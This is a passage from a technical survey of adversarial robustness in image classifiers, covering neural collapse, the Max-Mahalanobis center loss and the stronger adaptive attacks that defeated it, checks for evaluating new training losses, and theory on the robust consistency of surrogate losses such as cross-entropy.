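- The weights of the last layer become proportional to the class means.
- The network's predictions come to agree with those of a rule that picks the nearest class mean.

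For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of 96.4 degrees, which is the same as the angle between the MMC centres. The main difference is that training determines the size and orientation of the arrangement, whereas Pang and colleagues fix both in advance. Papyan and colleagues also prove that this arrangement is best for a linear classifier as the Gaussian noise in its features approaches zero. The 2018 paper found the same arrangement by maximising the smallest distance between class means.

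Neural collapse contradicts the claim that cross-entropy scatters features, at least on training images after long training. The loss doesn't require features to gather, so their gathering is another implicit bias of the training procedure.

Papyan and colleagues thought that collapse would also make networks more robust. For each dataset and architecture, they attacked 100 test images with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and divided the length of that change by the length of the image. Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. The mean is much larger because a few combinations of dataset and architecture account for much of the average gain. DeepFool can miss smaller changes that would alter the label, so the true gains could be lower.

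### Collapsed features under attack

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, examined what an attack does to collapsed features. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, until the features had collapsed. Perturbing the training images with ten PGD steps at a budget of 8/255 then reduced the networks' accuracy on them to zero.

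The perturbed features jumped from the mean of the true class to near the mean of another class rather than scattering, and deviated only slightly in direction. When Su and colleagues chose which wrong class to target, the attack succeeded on every image, and the features again ended up close to the direction of the chosen class. Random noise of similar size hardly disturbed the collapse.

These networks have dense, evenly spaced features and no robustness. An attacker needs to move the features only halfway to another class mean, but a change of 8/255 per pixel moved them nearly all the way. This would be expected if the feature map is very steep between the classes.

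Su and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, still with cross-entropy. In these networks, the features of clean and perturbed training images gathered around the same evenly spaced means, though the perturbed images' features were somewhat more spread out. Networks trained with the TRADES loss were robust, but their features did not collapse. Within classes, the features varied about ten times as much as those of the adversarially trained networks, and the class means were not evenly spaced. So collapse is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

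Collapse on the training set is also weak evidence of collapse on new images. Su and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that test features don't collapse under ordinary training, and found that test features were even further from collapse under adversarial training. So a network can cluster its training features tightly and still have a large robust generalisation gap.

They also found that a rule that picks the nearest class mean, applied to features from the earlier layers of ordinary networks, classified about 40% of the perturbed images correctly. However, the attack targeted the complete network, not this rule, so an adaptive attack would probably lower the figure.

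Later work disagrees about which arrangement of features is best:

- Cao, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, found that adversarial training shrinks the evenly spaced arrangement, and shrinks it more as the perturbation budget grows. Robust networks can therefore have class means that are closer together, which is consistent with robustness depending on the ratio of distance to steepness.
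- Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, blame the compression of features for fragility. They prove that the smallest successful perturbation can shrink, relative to that of an optimal classifier, as the input dimension grows.
- *CCAR* (2026) argues against even spacing, because it spreads the information about each class over all the dimensions. The method penalises this overlap, so that each class mainly uses its own block of features.
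- *3D-ANC* goes the other way and uses the evenly spaced arrangement as a defence for classifiers of 3D point clouds, on the grounds that entangled features make attacks easy.

None of these proposals has settled how the arrangement of features relates to robustness. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) derives bounds on how strongly a network's layers respond to small changes in the input, but describes the link between such bounds and the geometry of neural collapse as an open question.

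### The best case for the MMC loss

The MMC loss could still help for reasons other than density. Neural collapse takes hundreds of epochs because the gradient of cross-entropy fades once the network assigns a high probability to the right class. A squared distance to a fixed centre gives a direct signal throughout training. It also fixes the scale, so the network can't lower its loss by making the logits larger.

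If the architecture and the optimiser keep the feature map from becoming too steep, fixed targets can guarantee an input margin. Hu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the squared loss, with two classes separated by a gap on the unit sphere and a very wide one-hidden-layer network that stays close to its starting weights during training. The decision boundary stays at least a fixed distance from every possible input of either class, with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as the sample grows, up to a small term that depends on the width. Roughly, the network's output changes gradually, so it can't go from 1 to 0 right next to the data.

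The theorem doesn't establish how large that distance is compared with the best possible one, or that cross-entropy would do worse. It also doesn't apply to the deep networks that Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Those networks' targets were spaced like the MMC centres, but without adversarial training the networks had no robustness at the usual budget.

The argument is stronger when one combines the MMC loss with adversarial training. Let h be the features of an image, h′ those of a perturbed copy, and μ the centre of their class. Then

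½‖h − h′‖² ≤ ‖h − μ‖² + ‖h′ − μ‖²

Training on both images with the MMC loss makes the right side small, so the perturbation can't move the features far. Pang and colleagues point out that this has the same effect as adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method that explicitly penalises the distance between the two outputs. The loss does then limit the steepness of the feature map, but only for training images and the perturbations that the attack finds. Su and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training with cross-entropy already brings clean and perturbed training features to the same class means, so the MMC loss may add little.

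## The Max-Mahalanobis center loss: reported robustness and re-test

Pang and colleagues reported that the MMC loss, without adversarial training, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.6% to 24.8% with almost no drop in standard accuracy. In 2020, two other groups attacked networks trained with this loss and reduced their robust accuracy to zero or nearly zero.

### The original experiments

Pang and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network (ResNet-32) for 200 epochs with each of several losses. They attacked each trained network with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, using untargeted attacks to cause any wrong answer and targeted attacks to cause one chosen wrong answer. For both, the table gives the share of test images still classified correctly. The last column gives the average l-2 length of the smallest successful changes found by an untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack.

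| Training loss | Standard accuracy | Targeted PGD | Untargeted PGD | Average l-2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | at most 1% | 3.6% | 0.07 |
| Cross-entropy plus center loss | 92.8% | at most 1% | 4.3% | 0.07 |
| Cross-entropy with fixed centres | 92.4% | at most 1% | 9.7% | 0.10 |
| Large-margin Gaussian mixture | 92.5% | 8.9% | 4.9% | 0.12 |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% | – |
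| MMC | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% | 0.17 |

The version with random centres tests whether even spacing matters. Its centres have the same length as the MMC centres but point in random directions. This version kept most of the apparent gain, and Pang and colleagues concluded that dense features help on their own and that even spacing helps further.

The gain seemed to grow with network depth. A ResNet-110 had 31.4% accuracy under the untargeted attack with the MMC loss and 2.9% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-32 had 21.9% accuracy under attack with the MMC loss and 7.4% with cross-entropy, while its standard accuracy was about 72% with either loss.

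On CIFAR-100, the MMC network's accuracy was 21.9% under the untargeted attack but 15.1% under the targeted one. Any image that a targeted attack pushes into a wrong class also counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so the untargeted attack had missed some adversarial examples.

To check for masked gradients, Pang and colleagues used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient without computing it. In each trial, SPSA separately adds and subtracts the same small random change to the image, then estimates a slope from the difference in loss between the two results. At each step, it averages the slopes from a batch of trials. The MMC network kept 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a batch of 128, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192.

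These figures approach the 36.0% that remained after PGD, which also ran for ten steps. Pang and colleagues took this as evidence that the robustness was real. But both attacks tried to maximize the same loss, and a larger batch brings SPSA's gradient estimate closer to the true gradient. SPSA's results should therefore approach PGD's whether or not maximizing that loss produces adversarial examples.

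### Attacking the distance to the centres

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked 13 defences from recent machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. They chose the MMC loss to represent the many defences that replace cross-entropy, and expected it to be a strong candidate because it improves on the 2018 method, which uses the same centres.

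Since an MMC network picks the class with the nearest centre, Tramèr and colleagues used the distance to a centre as the loss for their attack. For features h and a wrong class i with centre μᵢ, the attack changes the image, within the budget, so as to minimise

‖h − μᵢ‖²

The attack repeats the search for each of the nine wrong classes and succeeds if any attempt changes the predicted label. At a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5%.

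Croce and Hein attacked the ResNet-110 that Pang's group released. The table shows how much the result depends on the attack's loss. The two PGD rows give the best of six versions, each with 100 steps and five restarts.

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 85.7% |
| PGD on the logit margin | 0.5% |
| Random search without gradients | 35.8% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% |

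The logit margin here is the largest wrong logit minus the logit of the true class. Tramèr and colleagues had left it as an exercise for readers whether this loss could bring accuracy towards zero, and the table shows that it can. The random search left accuracy at 35.8%, although every test image has an adversarial example. An attack that uses no gradients can therefore also greatly overestimate robustness.

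### Why cross-entropy was a poor test loss

The logits of an MMC network are the negative squared distances from the features to the centres. The squared distance between any two centres is 222, so an image whose features lie exactly on the correct centre has a logit of 0 for the true class and −222 for each of the others. Tramèr and colleagues found similar values in practice, with the largest logit near 0 and the rest near −200.

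With a gap of 200, the softmax gives each wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient then vanishes, as it did for the cat image with its logits multiplied by 100.

Dividing the logits by a large constant restores the gradient without changing any prediction. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this, accuracy under attack fell only from 24% to 18%, so the scale of the logits only partly explained why the attack was weak. Another possible reason for the weakness is that cross-entropy pulls the features towards all the wrong centres at once. For features on the correct centre, the nine pulls are equally strong and add up to a pull towards the origin, because the ten centres sum to zero. The features would have to move 10 units to reach the origin, where all the classes tie. An attack that targets one class at a time has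 to move them only 7.45 units to reach the boundary with that class.

### The disagreement over adaptive testing

The two groups disagree about how the original tests worked. Pang and colleagues write that they used adaptive attacks, and they list the attacks' losses in an appendix. For PGD and SPSA, the untargeted attack maximised the distance from the correct centre, and the targeted attack minimised the distance to the target's centre. Tramèr and colleagues write that the original tests maximised cross-entropy and that the original paper does not analyse adaptive attacks.

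The code that Pang's group released, *Max-Mahalanobis Training*, is consistent with either account. It relies on an attack library that uses cross-entropy, and running an adaptive attack requires editing a function in that library.

The published figures also leave it unclear whether Pang's group used a loss other than cross-entropy. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD on cross-entropy left the ResNet-110 with about 86% accuracy, far above the 31.4% in the original paper, which suggests that the group did use a different loss. But Tramèr and colleagues started from 24% accuracy before rescaling the logits, which is very close to the original 24.8%.

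The original attacks were too weak, even if they used the adapted losses. If the features again lie on the correct centre, we can compare moving them 10 units directly away from the origin with moving them 7.5 units towards the centre of a wrong class.

| Position of the features | Half the squared distance from the correct centre | The same, minus half the squared distance from the nearest wrong centre | Label |
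|---|---|---|---|
| On the correct centre | 0 | −111 | correct |
| 10 units further out | 50 | −222 | correct |
| 7.5 units towards a wrong centre | 28.1 | +0.7 | wrong |

Maximising the distance from the correct centre favours the second position over the third, even though the network still classifies the second correctly. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because maximising it doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Using the difference between the two distances avoids the problem, since the difference is positive exactly when the network predicts a wrong class.

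Pang and colleagues did use this difference, but only in the Carlini–Wagner attack, which gave results much less favourable to the MMC loss. The average successful change had an l-2 length of 0.17 with the MMC loss, compared with 0.63 for a network trained adversarially with cross-entropy. A change of length 0.17 spread evenly over all 3,072 values of an image would move each value by only 0.003, a tenth of the 8/255 budget. Real attacks don't spread their changes evenly, so the figure can't be converted into a robust accuracy. It did suggest that the network was still fragile.

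The original targeted attack had a different shortcoming, which was that it tried only one wrong class per image. It is described as using the same loss that Tramèr and colleagues later used successfully, but it left the model with 26.6% accuracy. If attacks aimed at each of the nine wrong classes failed independently 26.6% of the time, fewer than one image in 100,000 would withstand them all. The attempts are not independent, because some images are harder to attack than others, but trying every class is still a far stronger test.

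Tramèr's group contacted the researchers behind all 13 defences before publishing. All but one of the groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

### The MMC loss with adversarial training

Pang and colleagues also reported gains from combining the MMC loss with adversarial training, which the account by Tramèr and colleagues does not cover. When trained on targeted PGD, the ResNet-32 with the MMC loss had 53.5% accuracy under 50-step untargeted PGD, compared with 47.8% for cross-entropy. When trained on untargeted PGD, the two were much closer, at 55.0% and 53.9%.

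The larger gain looks somewhat suspicious because the accuracy of the MMC network trained on targeted PGD fell only from 53.5% to 45.1% when the test budget doubled to 16/255. The accuracy of its cross-entropy counterpart fell from 47.8% to 16.0%, and that of the MMC network trained on untargeted PGD fell from 55.0% to 27.7%. If the attack did not search the first network's loss effectively, it would produce this pattern, but greater robustness at large budgets could also produce it.

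Croce and Hein tested a released ResNet-32 that combines the MMC loss with adversarial training. The original paper reported 55.0% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced it to 43.48%. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone left 57.07%, so cross-entropy attacks still overestimated the robustness of the MMC network after adversarial training. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the same attack came within one percentage point of the full AutoAttack result.

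An accuracy of 43.48% shows real robustness, but adversarial training with cross-entropy achieves about the same. In the same tests, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 44.04%, and a ResNet-18 trained with a faster method reached 43.21%. These networks differ in size and training, so the comparison is rough.

A fair test would run AutoAttack on the ResNet-32 that Pang's group trained adversarially with cross-entropy. That network's accuracy under attack was 53.9% in the original table, and it would have to fall by more than ten points for the MMC network to remain more robust. Under AutoAttack, Mądry and colleagues' network scored three points below its reported accuracy. The released MMC network has a standard accuracy of 80.89%, compared with 81.8% in the original table, so it may come from a different training run.

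### Squared error and other changes to the loss

The MMC loss is a squared error with fixed targets, and other researchers had already reported that squared error makes networks robust. In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) trained three versions of a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of several earlier ones. The first used cross-entropy, the second used squared error on the softmax probabilities, and the third used squared error with a random codeword of 128 numbers as the target for each class. The third version chose the class whose codeword was nearest to its output.

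All three networks had about 93% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under 40 steps of untargeted PGD at a budget of 0.04, the cross-entropy network had 5.0% accuracy, the squared-error network 70.7% and the codeword network 89.7%. The codeword network's accuracy is higher than the best robust accuracy known today, even at the smaller budget of 8/255.

In the codeword results, a one-step attack outperformed an iterative one, which is one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. At a budget of 0.1, one large gradient step left 60.4% accuracy, while 40 small PGD steps left 83.9%. Ten larger steps left 39.0%. Saito and Roy had already replaced cross-entropy with squared error in their attacks on this network, but maximising squared error has the weakness described above.

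Saito and Roy also designed a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack that compares the distances from the network's output to the codewords. Against their network, it had a success rate of 86% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37% for the standard version, and 72% on MNIST, compared with 0.6%. Attacks on the cross-entropy network succeeded in every case, and Saito and Roy took this as a sign that their network was still more robust.

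That conclusion does not follow, because the Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget for changing an image. An attacker with no limit can replace the image with a picture of the target class, so a good search should succeed almost every time. The 14% of attacks that failed reflect the weakness of the search more than the robustness of the network. A useful comparison would measure the size of the changes needed, or the success rate within a fixed budget.

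Saito and Roy offered one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on an attack. Their upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the convolutional layers were up to three times smaller with squared error than with cross-entropy. But training with cross-entropy favors large logits, which also raise these bounds, so the comparison is of little use for judging the input margin unless the gaps between the outputs are also known.

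Later experiments by Hu and colleagues give a better idea of what squared error achieves. At a perturbation size of 4/255, their WRN-16-10 trained with squared error had 23.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD but less than 0.1% under AutoAttack.

The small advantage that remained at 2/255 also appeared on CIFAR-100, where Hu and colleagues found that squared error raised AutoAttack accuracy from 1.0% to 3.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 0.4% to 2.7% for a WRN-16-10. These are averages over five training runs, and the differences are much larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise, squared error raised the WRN-16-10's accuracy from 84.8% to 88.5% but made no difference for a ResNet-18.

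Several other methods change what a network learns to output or how it arranges its features, and strong attacks defeated them as well:

- The ensemble-diversity loss of 2019 trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Tramèr and colleagues note that the original attacks ran for only ten steps.
- Verma and Swami's error-correcting codes train an ensemble to produce a codeword for each class. Its implementation took the logarithm of its outputs twice, which made the gradients numerically unstable.
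- Mustafa and colleagues trained a network to restrict where its hidden features can lie.

The table compares the reported CIFAR-10 accuracies with the lowest ones that stronger attacks left.

| Method | Budget | Reported | After stronger attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC loss, ResNet-110 | 8/255 | 31.4% | 0.0% | Croce and Hein |
| Squared error, WRN-16-10 | 8/255 | 7.9% (PGD) | 0.0% | Hu and colleagues |
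| Ensemble diversity | 0.02 | 30.4% | 0.0% | Croce and Hein |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Restricted hidden features | 8/255 | 32.3% | 0.3% | Croce and Hein |

### Checks for a new loss

A new training loss usually changes the scale and shape of a network's outputs, so an attack that works well on cross-entropy networks may fail on the new ones for reasons unrelated to robustness. These cases suggest the following checks:

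- **Use the network's decision rule in the attack.** The attack should maximise a quantity that is positive exactly when the network errs, such as the distance to the correct centre minus the distance to the nearest wrong one.
- **Rescale the logits.** If multiplying them all by a constant changes the measured robust accuracy, the attack is unreliable.
- **Target each wrong class separately.** An image counts as robust only if every attempt fails. With many classes, AutoAttack limits the cost by trying the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
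- **Vary the steps and restarts.** For the network of Mustafa and colleagues, increasing the PGD step size from a tenth of the budget to twice the budget lowered accuracy from 17.0% to 4.4%.
- **Increase the budget until accuracy collapses.** At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% on ten equally common classes. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% at this budget, which Tramèr and colleagues recognised as a sign of masked gradients.
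- **Train a matching network with cross-entropy.** The two should share the architecture, data and training time, and each should face the strongest attack available for it. An identical attack can favour the new loss, as PGD on cross-entropy did with the MMC networks.
- **Run AutoAttack and release the weights.** Pang's group published its trained networks, which allowed Croce and Hein to test the MMC loss both with and without adversarial training.

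## One ambiguous input: why low adversarial cross-entropy need not mean few robust errors

An attack tests one trained network at a time. Theorists judge a training loss more generally, by whether making the loss as low as possible also makes the number of errors as low as possible. Cross-entropy has this property for standard errors but not for robust errors.

### Calibration and consistency

With two classes, cross-entropy is again the logistic loss, φ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)), where t is the label y times the score f(x). The classifier predicts +1 if the score is at least zero and −1 otherwise.

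*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) distinguishes two properties of such a surrogate loss. The loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose average loss approaches the lowest possible value also approaches the lowest possible error rate. Calibration is the same requirement at a single input, whose label is +1 with some fixed probability. Both definitions allow any classifier and ignore sample size, so the problem here is separate from the failure of robust error minimisation on some classes of finite VC dimension.

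For standard error, the two properties are equivalent when φ is continuous. A convex loss that is differentiable at zero has both exactly when its slope there is negative. The logistic loss has a slope of −1/2 at zero, so it has both properties.

Suppose an input has the label +1 with probability 0.7. The expected logistic loss is lowest, at 0.611, when the score is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Every negative score has an expected loss above log 2, which is 0.693, so a classifier whose expected loss is within 0.08 of the minimum must predict the more likely label. If the labels are equally likely, the best score is zero, but the sign of the score doesn't affect the error rate because either prediction is wrong half the time.

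### Scores that shrink towards zero

The sign of a score matters when an attacker can change it. Meunier and colleagues consider a single input x whose two labels are equally likely, and a classifier that gives x the score −1/n and every other input the score 1/n. If the label is +1, the attacker leaves x alone and the classifier wrongly predicts −1. If the label is −1, the attacker moves x slightly and the classifier wrongly predicts +1. The robust error is therefore 1, whereas a classifier that predicts the same label everywhere has a robust error of 1/2.

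In both cases t is −1/n, so the adversarial loss is log(1 + exp(1/n)), which falls towards log 2 as n grows. No classifier can have an adversarial loss below log 2, because the attacker can leave x unchanged, and the expected loss there is at least log 2.

| Scores around the input | Adversarial loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1.313 | 1 |
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.744 | 1 |
| −0.01 and 0.01 | 0.698 | 1 |
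| 1 everywhere | 0.813 | 0.5 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.693 | 0.5 |

The classifier with scores of −0.01 and 0.01 has a lower loss than the one with a constant score of 1, but twice the robust error. The exact minimiser, a score of zero everywhere, has a robust error of 1/2 because a zero counts as +1. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) point out in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* that studying exact minimisers is therefore not enough. They adapt the example to two classes, both spread uniformly over the same ball, with a budget large enough to move any point in the ball to any other.

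The attacker can create an ambiguous input even if the original data contain none. Suppose that the only cat is at 0 on a line, the only dog is at 1, and the attacker may move each by up to 0.6. The attacker can move both to 0.5, so no classifier can be right about both under attack, and the lowest possible robust error is 1/2. A classifier that gives a score of −1/n below 0.5 and 1/n above it makes no standard errors, but its robust error is 1. As n grows, its adversarial loss again approaches the minimum, log 2.

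### Which losses pass

The case against convex losses began with linear classifiers, when Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) argued in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that such losses are unsuitable for training them to be robust. If the weight vector has length 1, an l-2 attacker can lower t by exactly ε. At an input with equally likely labels, a convex loss is lowest at a score of zero, which is on the boundary, where the attacker always succeeds. A score further than ε from zero would halve the robust error. Bao and colleagues found non-convex losses that are calibrated because they penalise predictions too close to the boundary. They also showed that convex losses can be calibrated if the labels contain little noise.

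Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, went beyond linear classifiers. They concluded that many commonly used losses have no guarantee, but proved guarantees for several families of losses under realisability assumptions.

These two groups counted a score of zero as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object that no convex loss would then be consistent, even without an attacker. When both labels are equally likely at an input, a score of zero minimises the loss, but this convention gives it an error of 1 instead of 1/2. They count zero as a prediction of +1 and still find that no convex loss is calibrated against an attacker.

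The condition that Frank and Niles-Weed found is simple. Take a continuous loss that never increases with t and approaches zero for large t. It is consistent for robust error exactly when some score α satisfies

[φ(α) + φ(−α)] / 2 < φ(0)

The left side is the expected loss at an input whose labels are equally likely. A convex loss can't satisfy the condition, because its average over two opposite points is at least its value at their midpoint.

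| Loss | φ(t) | Value at zero | Lowest average | Consistent for robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−t)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(t)) | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Shifted sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(t − 2)) | 0.881 | 0.5 (in the limit) | yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 below zero, falling linearly to 0 at t = ρ | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

With the shifted sigmoid, the losses of the classifiers in the counterexample approach 0.881, far above the minimum of 0.5. In general, if a loss passes the test, every score in some interval around zero gives a loss at least a fixed amount above that of the best score. As the adversarial loss approaches its minimum, fewer and fewer perturbed inputs can have scores in that interval. Any score that changes sign within the perturbation budget must then jump across the interval, which increases the adversarial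 loss.

For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that if the average adversarial loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the robust error is within 0.01 of its own minimum. The proof is short because this loss is never smaller than the error count and the two have the same minimum under attack. But the loss is flat for negative t, so a misclassified image contributes no gradient, which can make training difficult.

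Squared error does not solve the problem, because (1 − t)² is convex and Meunier and colleagues' result applies to convex losses. With two classes and one feature, the MMC loss is also convex in t, so it fails for the same reason.

### How often ambiguity should matter

A loss that fails for some distributions may still work for others. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proves that, under reasonable assumptions about the distribution, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest possible robust error is essentially unique. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) defines "essentially unique" to mean that all classifiers with the lowest possible robust error are equivalent. Let A and B be the regions that two of these classifiers label +1. The two are equivalent if labeling any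 region that contains the overlap of A and B, and lies within their union, as +1 also gives the lowest possible robust error.

When both classes fill the same ball and the attacker's budget is large, labelling everything +1 and labelling everything −1 are both optimal, with a robust error of 1/2. These two classifiers are not equivalent, because a classifier that splits the ball in two lies between them but has a robust error of 1. Suppose instead that negative examples fill the range from 0 to 0.4, positive examples fill 0.6 to 1, and the attacker can move each example by up to 0.05. Any boundary between 0.45 and 0.55 is then optimal, as is any other labelling of that gap. All the optimal classifiers are equivalent, so minimising adversarial cross-entropy also minimises robust error.

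Meunier and colleagues prove the corresponding result for separated classes. If the lowest possible robust error is zero, every loss of the form φ(t) that is calibrated for standard error is also consistent for robust error. For cross-entropy one can see this directly, with any number of classes. A robust error means that some allowed perturbation lowers the probability of the true class to 1/2 or less, which costs at least log 2. Therefore

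robust error ≤ (average adversarial cross-entropy) / 0.693

An adversarial loss of 0.07 thus allows a robust error of at most about 10%. The bound is useless at a loss of 0.693, as in the counterexample. So a cross-entropy that is low in absolute terms does guarantee few robust errors, and the problem arises only when ambiguity keeps the minimum loss high. But the guarantee requires the true maximum loss over all perturbations, which PGD can underestimate.

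Exact ties are rare, but near-ties can cause similar trouble because training stops before it reaches the minimum. If the more likely label at a single input has probability 0.6, a classifier whose score changes sign within the budget has a loss at least 0.020 above the minimum. At a probability of 0.51, this lower bound falls to 0.0002, and training could easily stop with a gap that small.

On CIFAR-10, ambiguity seems to explain little of the shortfall. Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified nearly all the training images correctly under PGD at the usual budget, so the training set appears to contain few conflicts. Something else must cause the large drop in robust accuracy on test images.

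Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of 10,000 test images invalid after an attack, which gives a rough idea of the possible effect. If all 727 were exact ties, an optimal classifier would get about half of them right, and one with small scores of both signs would get none. The difference would be about 3.6 percentage points, compared with their best network's total robust error of 26 points. The true number of ties could be higher or lower.

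### How low adversarial cross-entropy can go

A high adversarial loss may mean that training has failed, or that no classifier could do better on the data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to compute a lower limit on this loss that holds for classifiers of any architecture.

Give each example a number ψ between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the classifier guarantees to the true class under every allowed perturbation. If examples from different classes can all reach the same point, the classifier must divide a total probability of 1 among them there. The lower bound is the solution of this problem:

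minimise the average of −log ψ over all examples, subject to the ψ of any such group adding up to at most 1.

For the cat at 0 and the dog at 1, the best choice of ψ is 1/2 for each, which gives a loss of log 2. If there are two dogs instead, and the cat can reach a common point with either of them, the lowest average loss is 0.637, with ψ equal to 1/3 for the cat and 2/3 for each dog. Minimising the number of errors gives a different solution, which classifies both dogs correctly and the cat incorrectly, so it is wrong on one example in three.

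That error rate, 0.333, is also a lower bound on the cross-entropy, because 1 − ψ never exceeds −log ψ. The new bound of 0.637 is much tighter. Earlier work computed bounds only for the error count, although most networks are trained with cross-entropy.

García Trillos and García Trillos first tested the method on three classes in the plane, with 20 random points each. The cross-entropy bound rose with the budget and reached log 3, or 1.10, once every point could be confused with the other classes. They then tested the method on MNIST, with 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The cross-entropy bound was again higher than the bound from the error count, and it rose in steps for l-infinity budgets.

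To save computation on MNIST, they considered conflicts among at most two or three classes at a time. This keeps the bound valid but can make it too low, although it made little difference at small budgets. Their solver did not converge for cross-entropy at large l-infinity budgets. The method bounds the loss only on a given sample, so the result for 200 digits does not give a limit for all handwritten digits or for CIFAR-10.

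### An attack that passes over real errors

With three or more classes, cross-entropy has another problem, which affects the inner maximisation of adversarial training. Suppose that the first class is correct and an attacker can choose between two perturbations:

| Probabilities of the three classes | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.916 | correct |
| 0.45, 0.55, 0 | 0.799 | wrong |

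An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation and misses the error, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, whereas the prediction also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The possible mismatch grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, a correct prediction can have a loss of almost log 10, or 2.30, while an error can have a loss barely above 0.693. With two classes there is no mismatch, because the probability of the true class determines the prediction.

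*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen even with a linear classifier and a perfect search. The classifier takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its three logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The image (0, −1) belongs to the first class, and the l-2 budget is 0.8.

The logits start at 1, 0 and 0. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the loss is 0.970 and the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still correct. Moving diagonally to (0.57, −0.43) gives a lower loss, 0.920, but the logits become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier predicts the third class. The cross-entropy attack lowers the true logit as far as possible and leaves the two wrong classes tied, while the diagonal move lowers the true logit less but also raises one wrong logit and lowers the other.

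### Different goals for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues' remedy is to let the attacker maximise the logit margin, which Croce and Hein had used against the MMC networks. An exact maximum finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, which remains useful because every error adds at least 0.693 to it. Since the two now optimise different quantities, the game is no longer zero-sum. Each training step works as follows:

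1. For each wrong class, search within the budget for the perturbation that most increases that class's logit minus the true logit.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest difference.
3. Update the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy on the resulting image.

Robey and colleagues call the attack BETA, for "best targeted attack", and the training method BETA-AT. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with five attacks, including PGD, BETA and PGD with an adaptive step size. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five. The best checkpoint is the one that did best on held-out images during training.

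| Training attack | Standard accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With ten steps and early stopping, the new attack adds only 0.7 points of robust accuracy and 1.7 points of standard accuracy. Its main benefit is that robust accuracy hardly falls late in training, whereas the network trained with PGD loses about four points. Robey and colleagues conclude that using the wrong surrogate in the attack causes robust overfitting. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues eliminated the overfitting with better generated images while keeping the usual kind of adversarial training.

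With ten classes, BETA needs nine searches per image, so its 20-step version takes 180 gradient steps per image, compared with ten in ordinary training. Robey and colleagues did not test these networks with the full AutoAttack, so the networks' robust accuracy could be somewhat lower than the table shows.

The same experiment gives an idea of how often cross-entropy misses errors in practice. At its best checkpoint, the network trained with PGD kept 45.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 43.6% under ten steps of BETA. The 2.3-point difference includes any effect of BETA searching for each wrong class separately, so the choice of loss may account for only part of it.

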